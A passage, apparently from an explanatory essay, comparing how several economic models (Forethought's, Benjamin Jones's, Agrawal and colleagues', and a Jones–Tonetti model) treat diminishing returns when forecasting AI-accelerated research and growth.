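Forethought's model assumes logarithmic returns only if progress is counted in doublings, and an explosion is still possible under that assumption. Straight-line forecasts of the Epoch index assume something similar about the computing power used for training.

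Benjamin Jones's speed-ups apply to the moment when AI arrives, before any change in how hard the problems are, so they don't depend on assumptions about diminishing returns. A separate parameter in his model covers what happens later, and for economic growth and computer chips he expects the long-run gain to be smaller than the initial one. Agrawal and colleagues' formula predicts faster growth than a logarithm does. It makes new ideas proportional to the existing stock, so a constant number of scientists with constant productivity would produce exponential growth. They know that measured productivity has been falling, but their formula doesn't explain why.

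Some of the slowest forecasts don't use a logarithm either. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Charles Jones, who also developed the recipe model, and Tonetti. In that model, automation eventually accelerates economic growth, but output is only 4 percent above its previous path after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40. The delay comes from slowly improving tasks that people still do. The gains start small and build up over decades, whereas in the hundredfold example nearly half of the first decade's progress comes in the first year.
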